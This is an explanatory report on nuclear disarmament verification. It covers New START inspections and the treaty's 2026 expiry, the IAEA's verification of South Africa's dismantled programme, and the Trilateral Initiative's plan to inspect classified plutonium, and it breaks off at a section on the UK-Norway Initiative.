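Verification started with each side's declarations about its own forces. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each government had to declare twice a year how many warheads it had deployed, how many of them were on land-based and on submarine-launched missiles, and how many were at each missile and submarine base. A shared database also listed the type and location of every missile, launcher and bomber the treaty covered.

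Notifications kept the database current between declarations. Each government had to tell the other when it moved a missile between declared sites, put one into service or took one out of service. It also had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. The two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, which the owner applied and could never change. Inspectors could read these numbers on site. If they found a missile whose number was not in the database, or one at a different base from the one listed, they had evidence of a violation without counting the whole force.

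Each side could independently check launchers, bombers and construction work by satellite. The two governments could also exchange telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, from up to five launches a year. A Bilateral Consultative Commission met twice a year to deal with complaints.

The treaty allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten could be Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. Eight could be Type Two inspections, at sites such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, where inspectors checked weapons that were not deployed or confirmed that the owner had destroyed them. The two sides did not always use their full allowance. The State Department's tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, shows 14 American and 12 Russian inspections by October of the treaty's second year. The two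 countries carried out 328 inspections in all.

The Heritage Foundation complained that New START kept very little of START I's verification intact. The most obvious loss was permanent factory monitoring. The Congressional Research Service reports the case for a lighter system, which is that after fifteen years of START I the United States had a good count of Russia's mobile missiles, and Russia was adding fewer than ten a year. The Service also calculates that New START's 18 inspections were equivalent to 28 under START I, because a Type One inspection combined two of the old kinds.

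### Counting the warheads on one missile

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* regulates the visits in detail, down to the two rolls of adhesive tape in the inspectors' luggage. A Type One inspection by an American team at a Russian base with missiles in silos would go as follows.

1. The team flies to an agreed point of entry and, within four hours of landing, names the base it wants to inspect.
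2. Within an hour of that, the Russians must freeze the base. They may not remove missiles, open closed silos, or start adding or removing warheads.
3. At the base, the Russians declare how many re-entry vehicles are on each deployed missile. A re-entry vehicle is the cone-shaped shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Suppose they declare four for one particular missile.
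4. The inspectors choose that missile. They confirm that they are at the right silo with a satellite-navigation receiver, which the Russians supply and the Americans have tested and sealed beforehand.
5. From a spot normally within 50 metres, the inspectors watch the silo door open. The Russians must show them that any vehicle or container going in or out is not carrying re-entry vehicles.
6. The Russians may take the missile's front section to a closed room, which the inspectors first check for spare re-entry vehicles. The inspectors then guard or seal the exits while the Russians, out of sight, put covers over the re-entry vehicles.
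7. Each inspector may look at the front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away. The covers must hide the design but leave the number obvious. If the inspectors count four objects, the declaration was right. If they count five, Russia has more warheads on the missile than it declared.
8. Finally, the inspectors look around the room and under the nose shroud for any re-entry vehicle that the Russians left out of the count.

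The inspectors could not take measurements to check whether the covered cones contained nuclear warheads. The host could use radiation detectors only to show that some other object on the missile was not nuclear. The host's staff first measured the background radiation away from the missile, took the average count, B, and calculated a threshold of B + 4√B. For a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. The inspectors accepted that the object was non-nuclear if its count was at or below the threshold. Random variation in such a count is typically about √B, so a non-nuclear object would very rarely fail.

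Counting cones was enough under New START because the treaty set a limit on warheads. A state that wanted to exceed the limit would hide warheads. It would gain nothing by passing off a dummy as a real one, because the dummy would count toward the limit. Under a disarmament treaty, however, a state that had promised to destroy 100 warheads could hand over 100 dummies and keep the real ones. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that each object was a real warhead, and they gained no experience of doing that under New START.

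The inspectors could also check only one missile per visit, out of several hundred. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it had done so on one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10 per cent. In practice, some inspections went to bomber bases and satellite images could guide the choice of site, so the checks were not random. The sample was still adequate for its purpose, because cheating on one missile in a hundred would have added perhaps a dozen or two warheads to 1,550, and cheating on a larger scale would probably have been discovered within a year or two.

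### One bomber, one warhead

Under the treaty, each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector would have found none, and the negotiators had to set a number by convention.

The choice of counting method makes a large difference. In 2010 the United States planned to keep up to 60 nuclear bombers under the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of New START's expiry, estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for US bombers. The two methods compare as follows for a US force at the treaty limit with 60 bombers.

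| | Treaty count | Count including available bomber weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on missiles | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| Bomber weapons | 60 | Up to 800 |
| Total | 1,550 | Up to 2,290 |

The second total is 48 per cent higher. The bombers' weapons are in storage, including hundreds at the bomber bases, where crews could load them within days or weeks. Counting them as deployed would exaggerate what is ready to launch today, but a disarmament inspector would need to count every one. START I's rule also undercounted bomber weapons, though by less. It counted a US bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles as ten warheads, when the aircraft could carry up to 20.

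### What the inspectors never checked

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, or 3,100 between them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the two countries had 10,462 warheads in total in January 2026, so the limit covered about 30 per cent of their weapons at most, and no inspector checked the rest.

Many of those weapons are warheads in storage. A country could meet New START's limit by moving warheads from missiles into storage, where they no longer counted, and could later put them back. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines and at most about 400 to its land-based missiles, though loading the land-based missiles would take years. It estimates that Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded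 everything they could, including their bombers, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, although the federation considers that highly unlikely.

Some of the cuts in launchers were reversible too. Under START I, a submarine's launch tubes counted towards the treaty's limits until the owner cut them out or removed the submarine's entire missile section. Under New START, the owner only had to disable individual tubes. The United States disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its missile submarines, and in July 2025 Congress provided 62 million dollars towards reopening them after the treaty expired. Russian officials had complained for years about the way the United States converted launchers.

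The treaty did not cover shorter-range weapons, which include bombs for fighter aircraft and warheads for naval weapons and shorter-range missiles. US officials have estimated that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 of them. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate limits on these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The treaty also did not cover two new Russian weapons, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone.

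None of the treaties provided for verifying the dismantlement of warheads. The two countries came closest in March 1997, when Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that a third START treaty should include measures to make warhead stocks transparent and to destroy warheads, but their governments never concluded that treaty. Under a separate deal from 1993, the United States bought 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian weapons for use as reactor fuel. American monitors observed the plants that diluted the uranium and could measure the material and inspect records, but they did not see Russia take the warheads apart. A plan for the IAEA to inspect surplus material from both countries never took effect.

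### Cuts that nobody inspected

Some of the largest reductions involved no treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and take shorter-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar promises, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. START I, by comparison, had taken nine years to negotiate. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and US officials were more worried about who would control thousands of small, portable weapons than about verifying their destruction.

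These presidential initiatives removed many thousands of weapons from service, but the exact number is unknown because there were no declarations or inspections. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock of such weapons in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. Russia later reported that it had cut its stock by three-quarters. In 2004 a senior US official said that Russia had not entirely kept its promises on weapons for ground forces, and Moscow answered that it had no legal obligation. The two governments had no joint commission to settle the question and no right to visit each other's bases. The initiatives were probably still worthwhile, since waiting for a verified treaty would have left the weapons in the field during the Soviet collapse.

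Britain and France also cut their arsenals without outside inspection. Britain had about 500 warheads in the late 1970s. It retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998, leaving only its submarine missiles, and in 2010 it announced it would cut its stockpile to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it abandoned that plan and raised its ceiling to 260. Other governments could not confirm the earlier cuts, and no treaty let them challenge the reversal.

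France's stockpile has fallen from about 540 warheads in the early 1990s to roughly half that now. France scrapped all its land-based nuclear missiles and closed the plants that made plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In 2008 it invited foreign diplomats to tour the closed plants. The tour was unusually open for a nuclear-weapon state, and a closed enrichment plant is hard to fake. But France decided what the visitors would see, and they had no right to take measurements or return.

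### What other states were told

Countries outside New START learned little from its inspections. The United States published both sides' totals every six months, along with the number of inspections. Each government could release its own detailed figures but needed the other's consent to release the figures it had received. Under START I, the two had made public much of the data they exchanged. New START inspection reports went only to the two governments, so a non-nuclear-weapon state that wanted to know whether Russia was complying had to rely on what Washington and Moscow said.

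According to NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*, the US executive branch also had to keep the Senate informed through annual reports on the treaty and on Russia's arsenal, and through briefings before and after each meeting of the joint commission. These duties ended when the treaty expired.

New START also left each party to judge whether the other had broken it. The joint commission could discuss an accusation, but it had no independent members and could not issue a ruling.

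### From pause to expiry

Both governments agreed to suspend inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and they never resumed. In 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to readmit American inspectors and would not convene the joint commission. On 28 February 2023 it formally told the United States that it was suspending the treaty. It stopped sending data and notifications but promised to stay within the numerical limits. Vladimir Putin said that Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return.

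For the next two years, the United States had to judge Russia's compliance from satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In January 2025 the U.S. State Department reported "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites can't detect how many re-entry vehicles are under a missile's nose shroud. The department conceded that inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty either.

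In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but apparently gave no formal answer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump wrote that day that the two countries should negotiate a better treaty instead of extending New START.

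### Since February 2026

In the first days after New START expired, the two governments seemed close to an informal arrangement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while they held talks. The Federation of American Scientists noted that neither president had approved it. The Congressional Research Service, writing three weeks later, lists no such deal, only a Russian statement of 11 February that Moscow would observe the old limits as long as Washington did.

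The talks did not follow. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva accused the United States of preparing to load stored warheads and re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons, Russian state media reported (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). The envoy conceded that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warhead numbers. By August a source was telling the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

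On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. It also reports one possible shift, in that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. But the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

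The Federation of American Scientists thinks American, Russian and Chinese inspectors are unlikely to visit each other's bases soon. It suggests an agreement based on "cooperative technical means", under which states would use satellites to verify each other's missile launchers and bombers. This could restore some confidence about delivery vehicles, but it would not replace inspectors' counts of the warheads on individual missiles.

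As of early December 2026, the United States and Russia have no agreed limits on their nuclear forces and no inspections of them. A 1988 agreement, which Russia said in 2023 it would continue to observe, requires them to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles but gives neither side a right to inspect. The IAEA can still visit civilian facilities that the two countries have volunteered, but it has no authority to inspect their warheads or missiles.

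## What the IAEA has verified: South Africa and the Trilateral Initiative

The IAEA has dealt directly with the end of a nuclear arsenal only once. In 1993 its inspectors examined South Africa's abandoned weapons programme and found nothing to contradict the government's statement that it had taken its bombs apart. From 1996 to 2002 the agency worked with the United States and Russia on a way to inspect plutonium from dismantled warheads without revealing how the warheads were made. The method looked workable, but neither country ever submitted any plutonium for inspection under it.

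### Authority that depends on a request

The IAEA's Statute, which took effect in 1957, says the agency may apply safeguards to an agreement between two or more states at their request, or to any of a single state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Chalmers reads this as covering disarmament agreements. He also cites a clause requiring the agency to follow UN policies "furthering the establishment of safeguarded worldwide disarmament".

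The Statute therefore permits the IAEA to verify disarmament but doesn't oblige any state to let it in. Article III of the NPT, by contrast, requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspectors. Chalmers finds that the agency can verify disarmament only if the parties to an agreement ask it to or the UN Security Council decides it should, leaving aside the remote possibility of a ruling by the International Court of Justice. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto a Security Council order to inspect its own arsenal. Even after a request, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors has to approve the agreement.

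The agency has little reason to train people for disarmament work while no request is pending. Its director general acknowledged in 2013 that it was "lacking" in this area. In 2014 its member states resolved that it "must remain ready to assist" with any disarmament tasks "that it may be requested to carry out". Chalmers's organisation surveyed member states in 2014 and 2015 and found strong support for a broad IAEA role in disarmament but no agreement on how the agency should prepare for one.

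Kelley (2023) writes flatly in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that eliminating nuclear weapons is not part of the IAEA's mandate. He is an American weapons engineer who inspected former weapons programmes for the agency in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. His view is compatible with Chalmers's, because the agency is allowed to do this work but not required to.

The three countries Kelley visited admitted inspectors on different terms. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council forced Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere and question anyone. Libya gave up its programme voluntarily in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq. South Africa, the only one of the three that had finished a weapon, invited the IAEA in although no treaty required it to. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up their inherited Soviet weapons in the 1990s, but Kelley notes that no international body systematically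 verified this.

### South Africa's bombs

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, supposedly for use in mining, and turned it into a weapons programme in 1974. It chose the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another. A pilot plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, enriched the uranium.

According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had six complete devices when the government stopped production in November 1989, and had made the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh. (Kelley counts seven devices, presumably including the unfinished one.) In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction. Workers melted down the cores, and the state Atomic Energy Corporation had all the uranium back by 6 September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT in July, and its safeguards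 agreement took effect on 16 September.

When IAEA inspectors arrived that November, they were therefore examining a stock of uranium. South Africa had to tell them how much uranium it had, but not what the material had been for. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that neither the country's first inventory nor the agency's report on it in September 1992 mentioned weapons.

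The IAEA report *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) shows how much an honest inspection can miss. Acting on information, the inspection team asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert. It found a metal building and a large concrete ramp, took samples, and reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. That finding was accurate, but South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground nuclear tests, and the report does not mention them.

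De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. Officials had spent the previous week destroying the programme's documents. He then invited the IAEA to inspect any site connected with the weapons. The inspectors had been checking whether South Africa had declared all its uranium, and now they had to check whether it had really disarmed. The uranium still mattered most, because if South Africa had made more than it had declared, it might still have a bomb.

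### Reconstructing what the enrichment plant had made

Inspectors could weigh and sample the uranium that South Africa showed them. They checked whether there had ever been more by using a material balance, which compares what went into the plant with what came out.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that matters for bombs, and enrichment raises that share. An enrichment plant can't create or destroy uranium-235. It only divides it between two streams, a small one of enriched product and a large one of depleted uranium. The uranium-235 in the feed should therefore equal the uranium-235 in the two streams, plus whatever has stuck to the equipment or gone into waste:

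unexplained uranium-235 = feed − enriched product − depleted uranium

The IAEA did not publish South Africa's figures in its two reports, so the example below uses invented numbers for a plant that has run for many years.

| | Total uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 200,000 kg | 0.711% | 1,422 kg |
| Highly enriched product | 500 kg | 90% | 450 kg |
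| Depleted uranium | 199,500 kg | 0.480% | 958 kg |
| Unexplained | | | 14 kg |

The 14-kilogram gap is smaller than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms, but it depends almost entirely on the figure for the uranium-235 content of the depleted uranium. If the true content was 0.487 per cent instead of 0.480, there would be no gap.

A small error in the records could also hide a large theft. Suppose the plant had secretly made another 100 kilograms of product, enough for three or four bombs by the IAEA's measure. The extra uranium-235 would have come from the depleted stream, lowering that stream's uranium-235 content to about 0.435 per cent. If the plant's staff recorded 0.480 per cent anyway, the books would still match the table. An inspector could detect this only by sampling the depleted uranium or finding a conflict with another record.

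In 1992 the inspectors found apparent discrepancies at both of South Africa's enrichment plants, the pilot plant and a larger one that made low-enriched reactor fuel. The depleted uranium was a likely cause. The pilot plant's staff had measured the enriched product to the standards of the time, but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium because it was worth so little. Managers had also been unwilling to interrupt production so that staff could drain the equipment and measure its contents.

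The inspectors also worked out how much enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made. They compared its records of feed and product with its electricity use and with records of which parts of the plant had been running and when. High electricity use while the plant was recorded as idle could have indicated undeclared production. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The electricity figures began only in 1980, however, so they did not cover the first period of highly enriched uranium production, from January 1978 to August 1979.

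The team examined many thousands of records over the following year and made four more visits. It learned that chemical reactions between the plant's unusual gas mixture and its building materials had used up some of the uranium. By September 1993 the pilot plant's discrepancy had shrunk substantially. The IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent and that the plant could not have made much more than South Africa had declared.

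Finally, the inspectors traced the uranium through the weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Corporation had supplied it to Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the bombs, and both had recorded the transfers. Armscor's dismantling records were detailed enough to compare with the corporation's accounts. The team concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back and was under safeguards. It also compared the identification numbers on surviving bomb parts with Armscor's log books, which recorded how it built each device.

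All of this evidence came from the government under inspection, but its quantity and variety made it persuasive. To hide a bomb's worth of uranium, South Africa would have had to falsify more than a decade of feed registers, running times and transfer records so that they still agreed with the inspectors' own measurements, and to start doing so before it knew that anyone would check.

### What the inspectors could not establish

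No inspector saw South Africa dismantle a bomb. The IAEA team had handwritten lists of the parts removed from the deliverable weapons, but South Africa said it had kept no such records for its experimental models or for its first device, which it had built for a demonstration test. It also had no record of how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used, and said it had considered this uranium ordinary metal.

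South Africa also kept the source of some imported uranium secret. It had bought the uranium while under international sanctions and withheld the shipping documents to protect its suppliers. This could have mattered for the material balance, because a plant fed with low-enriched uranium can produce far more bomb material than the same plant fed with natural uranium. The team's samples showed no sign that South Africa had used low-enriched feed. The inspectors also agreed not to ask about foreign help or about the missiles and aircraft that might have carried the bombs. Kelley considers these limits reasonable and says they did not hinder the inspectors' work.

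The agency cautiously reported that the evidence was "consistent with" South Africa's account and that its team had found "no indication" that sensitive parts remained. The agency had still not explained the discrepancy at the larger enrichment plant. It did not formally conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for, and specialists were still working out the contents of some uranium waste in 2012.

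Much of the evidence can no longer be re-examined. The inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining parts, photographs and drawings that could show how the bombs worked, and keeping the archive for only three more months in case of further questions. They had good reason, since bomb designs are dangerous wherever they are stored. But Kelley's first lesson from the three countries is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. By his account, the IAEA also lost its own files on the day-to-day work in the late 1990s, and some that turned up in 2008 were shredded.

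The team set a practical standard for irreversibility, meaning how slow, costly and visible it would be for a disarmed state to rearm. It counted the Kalahari test shafts as useless once restoring them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones, and inspectors watched workers fill them with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete. But South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium metal, which it has used to make medical isotopes under IAEA inspection. The inspections would probably reveal an attempt to turn the metal back into bombs, but South Africa would not need to enrich any uranium first.

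The work took few people. Kelley was the only weapons engineer on the IAEA's payroll who took part, and he spent about 30 days in the field examining the claim that South Africa had built and destroyed bombs. Checking the uranium accounts took hundreds of working days. The inspectors stayed in ordinary hotels and drove rental cars. But South Africa had only six simple devices, one plant that made highly enriched uranium, and a government that wanted the inspectors to succeed.

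### The same method on a large arsenal

The United States has been more open about its plutonium than any other nuclear-armed state. *Plutonium: The First 50Years*, its 1996 account, shows that the government had acquired about 111 tonnes since 1944. After subtracting what had been used in tests, lost to waste or otherwise disposed of, the government still could not explain a 2.8-tonne difference between its records and its stocks.

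That is an error of 2.5 per cent, which is respectable for half a century of industrial chemistry that began in wartime. But the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms:

2,800 kg ÷ 8 kg = 350 significant quantities

The same 2.5 per cent error on the 450 kilograms of uranium-235 in the invented example would be about 11 kilograms, less than half a significant quantity. So accounts with the same percentage error could nearly rule out a hidden bomb in a small programme but leave enough material unexplained for hundreds in a large one. Fetter and Oelrich thought a cheater might need as many as a hundred hidden weapons to gain anything. The unexplained American plutonium would be enough for more than 300.

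Most of the plutonium missing from US accounts probably never existed or is stuck in pipes, filters and waste drums. Early estimates of how much plutonium a reactor had made were rough, and so were measurements of scrap. Neither the US government nor an international inspector could prove this explanation. The Trilateral Initiative had a less ambitious aim than a full account. It tried to ensure that the plutonium the United States and Russia were willing to give up never went back into weapons.

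### A way to inspect secret plutonium

The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. The agency could already inspect some surplus American material. In 1993 the United States had offered it ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium, but under a voluntary agreement that let the United States withdraw the material at any time. Under the planned system, each country would choose what to submit, but once it had done so, inspections would be compulsory and the material could never return to military use.

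The two countries wanted to be able to submit plutonium while it was still in the form of warhead parts. Converting the parts into an unclassified form would be expensive. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project from beginning to end, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that waiting for conversion could delay inspections by decades. Ordinary safeguards could not be used on the parts because the required declarations and samples would have revealed warhead secrets.

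Shea writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the partners decided to accept classified objects without trying to prove that these came from weapons. They could have limited the system to unclassified material, which would have required nothing new. They could also have tried to confirm that each object was a warhead or part of one, or to follow warheads from the moment crews removed them from their missiles.

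The partners first looked for a measurement that would reveal no secrets even if inspectors saw all the data, but they found none. Every method the IAEA used on civilian plutonium would have revealed something secret. So they chose to measure a few attributes, meaning general properties that plutonium from any warhead would have, and to hide the readings behind an information barrier.

| Attribute | Threshold | How the equipment would measure it |
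|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Present or absent | Gamma rays |
| Weapon-grade composition | At least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 | Gamma rays |
| Mass | Above a minimum agreed for each facility | Neutrons and gamma rays together |

Each plutonium isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector can identify plutonium and compare the amounts of the two isotopes. To find the mass, the equipment would also count neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own, releasing several neutrons at once, and the rate of these bursts shows how much plutonium-240 is present.

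Suppose that a sealed container holds a warhead part. The neutron counter finds 180 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that this is 6 per cent of the plutonium. The total mass is then 180 ÷ 0.06 = 3,000 grams, or 3 kilograms. If nearly all the rest is plutonium-239, there is over fifteen times as much of it as of plutonium-240. With an agreed minimum of 2 kilograms, the container passes. (These numbers are also invented.)

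The detectors and the computer that did these calculations would sit inside an enclosure designed to contain secret data and block outside signals, so that nobody could read the measurements or tamper with them remotely. If anyone opened the enclosure, a security circuit would shut the system down. The display would show the inspector only whether the results met the thresholds, which were not secret.

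The country under inspection would have to build this equipment itself, and its security officials would certify that it revealed no secrets. Because inspectors would depend on a machine their hosts had made, the IAEA planned to test it with plutonium samples of known composition, some of which should pass and some fail. Even so, in 2001 Shea called authentication, the task of confirming that the machine gave true results, the agency's most challenging problem. Britain and Norway later worked on it in their joint exercises.

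### Attributes or templates

The main alternative is template matching. The equipment would record the radiation pattern of one genuine warhead or component and compare later objects of the same type against it, again behind an information barrier. The inspector would learn whether each object matched the reference.

A match would be much stronger evidence than a set of attributes. Any lump of weapon-grade plutonium heavier than the minimum would pass the attribute test, whether it came from a warhead or a factory. This hardly mattered for the Trilateral Initiative, because a country that submitted such a lump would be giving up plutonium fit for weapons either way. It would be a serious problem under a treaty to destroy a fixed number of warheads, because a country could pass off spare plutonium as a warhead.

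But to use templates, inspectors need some reason to believe that the first object is a real warhead, for example by choosing it themselves from a deployed missile. Each type of warhead needs its own template. The recorded pattern is also secret, and someone has to store it for years so that the inspectors can't read it and the host can't change it. Shea cites both the security risk and the problem of authenticating templates as reasons for choosing the simpler method.

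The attribute test also gave the IAEA only a lower limit on the amount of plutonium. If 1,000 containers each passed a 2-kilogram threshold, the agency could confirm only 2 tonnes, even if they held 4. Ordinary accounting could resume only after conversion. Under the plan, inspectors would monitor the sealed containers entering each conversion plant and use normal methods to measure the unclassified material coming out. They would enter the plant only once a year, under restrictions that protected its secrets, to check that no warhead parts were accumulating inside.

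To decide how many containers to check, the partners informally assumed that losing about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could have strategic significance. If someone has tampered with 1 per cent of the containers in a large store, an inspector must measure about 300 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). For a stock of 34 tonnes, 1 per cent is 340 kilograms of plutonium, or about 42 significant quantities. This standard was more lenient than that of civilian safeguards, under which the IAEA looks for the loss of a single significant quantity. Shea explains that ordinary safeguards exist to stop a state from getting its first bomb, while these two countries already had thousands.

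### Why no agreement entered use

By late 2001 the Trilateral Initiative was nearly complete. The partners had negotiated a model agreement that either country could sign with the IAEA, and had essentially agreed how inspectors would begin work at plutonium stores at Mayak in Russia and the Savannah River site in South Carolina. The 2000 NPT review conference had called on them to complete the initiative. Six days after the 11 September attacks, the US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, told his Russian and IAEA counterparts that it might now be more important than ever.

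The initiative ended a year later. The partners' working group reported that it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from inspecting the material, and the two governments declared the initiative a success. Each could decide whether to go further, and neither did. Shea later said they had decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

He mostly blames changes of government. George W. Bush's administration did not support the disarmament steps that the 2000 conference had agreed, which included the initiative, and Vladimir Putin's was less enthusiastic than Boris Yeltsin's had been. In 2001 the two countries had also still not agreed which plutonium to submit, and nobody had settled who would pay for the inspections.

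Kelley gives a different explanation. He writes that the partners saw too great a risk of design information leaking to inspectors from non-nuclear-weapon states, even though the United States and Russia might have accepted the flaws in the equipment between themselves. But Laura Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer who worked on the model agreement, says in the VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* that the project showed the agency could verify even classified material without seeing sensitive information.

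The working group's finding supports Rockwood, although she and Shea had spent years on the project and had some stake in calling it a technical success. The equipment was less finished than the legal text. Nobody had built a system for a real facility, and scientists did not demonstrate a full prototype until 2009. Still, if leaks had been the only objection, the two governments could have kept working on the equipment or restricted who saw it, but they stopped when the next step was to submit actual plutonium.

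Rockwood argues that the model agreement could still be the basis for an agreement between the IAEA and any nuclear-weapon state that wanted to show it had released material from its weapons programme. In 2008 Shea thought that Russia or the United States could turn the model into a working agreement within a few months.

### The plutonium disposition agreement

The initiative was still under way when a separate deal between the United States and Russia drew political attention away from it. Under the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, signed in 2000, each country promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, or 4,250 significant quantities, mostly by burning it as reactor fuel. A different team of American officials negotiated this agreement, and the IAEA first heard of it when the talks were nearly finished.

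In principle the two projects fitted together well, because the disposition agreement committed the countries to dispose of specific quantities of plutonium and the Trilateral Initiative offered a way to inspect them. In 2001 Shea expected most of each side's 34 tonnes to come under the new inspections. But the agreement only called for "early consultations" with the IAEA about verification, and seven years later these had not taken place.

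The United States and Russia revised their Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement in 2010. The US State Department, which Chalmers quotes, says the agreement entered into force on 13 July 2011 and that the parties and the IAEA would monitor the work. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that the agreement never took effect. President Dmitry Medvedev signed a ratification law in 2011, but the law was to enter into force ten days after its official publication, and Russia never published it.

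The agreement broke down over the method of disposal. The United States found it too expensive to turn its plutonium into reactor fuel and decided instead to dilute it and bury it in New Mexico. It went ahead without the Russian consent the agreement required. Putin complained that the United States could later dig the plutonium up and purify it. Russia did not particularly need the Americans to destroy their surplus, but it had reason to object when they changed a binding agreement on their own. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, and RFE/RL's *Putin Signs Law Suspending U.S.-Russian Plutonium Agreement* reports that the suspension law set preconditions for resuming it.

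Nine years later Russia left the agreement altogether. According to the IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), a translation of the Russian law, the lower house of parliament voted to withdraw on 8 October 2025, the upper house approved the decision on 22 October, and Putin signed the law on 27 October.

By then the United States had changed course again. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered a halt to most of the dilution programme. The Department of Energy (2026) has since begun negotiating with five companies that want to turn nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium into reactor fuel or use it in reactor research. The department promises "strict independent oversight" but does not say who would provide it.

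When Putin suspended the agreement in 2016, he also decreed that Russia would not use the plutonium it covered for weapons or any other military purpose. The IPFM notes that the 2025 law does not revoke this decree, so the decree appears to remain in force, although its legal status is unclear. Russia will probably keep the promise, because it has far more weapon-grade plutonium than it needs. But Putin could cancel it with another decree, and no inspector has the right to check whether Russia is keeping it.

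## The UK-Norway Initiative: can a state without nuclear weapons inspect a warhead's dismantlement?

When the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, nobody had settled how inspectors could trust a measuring machine that their hosts had built. Britain and Norway took up that problem in 2007. They also studied the broader question of how much of a warhead's dismantlement a country without nuclear weapons could check, given that the NPT forbids it to learn how the warhead works. No nuclear-weapon state had tried such research with a non-nuclear-weapon state before.

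### Why Britain and Norway worked together

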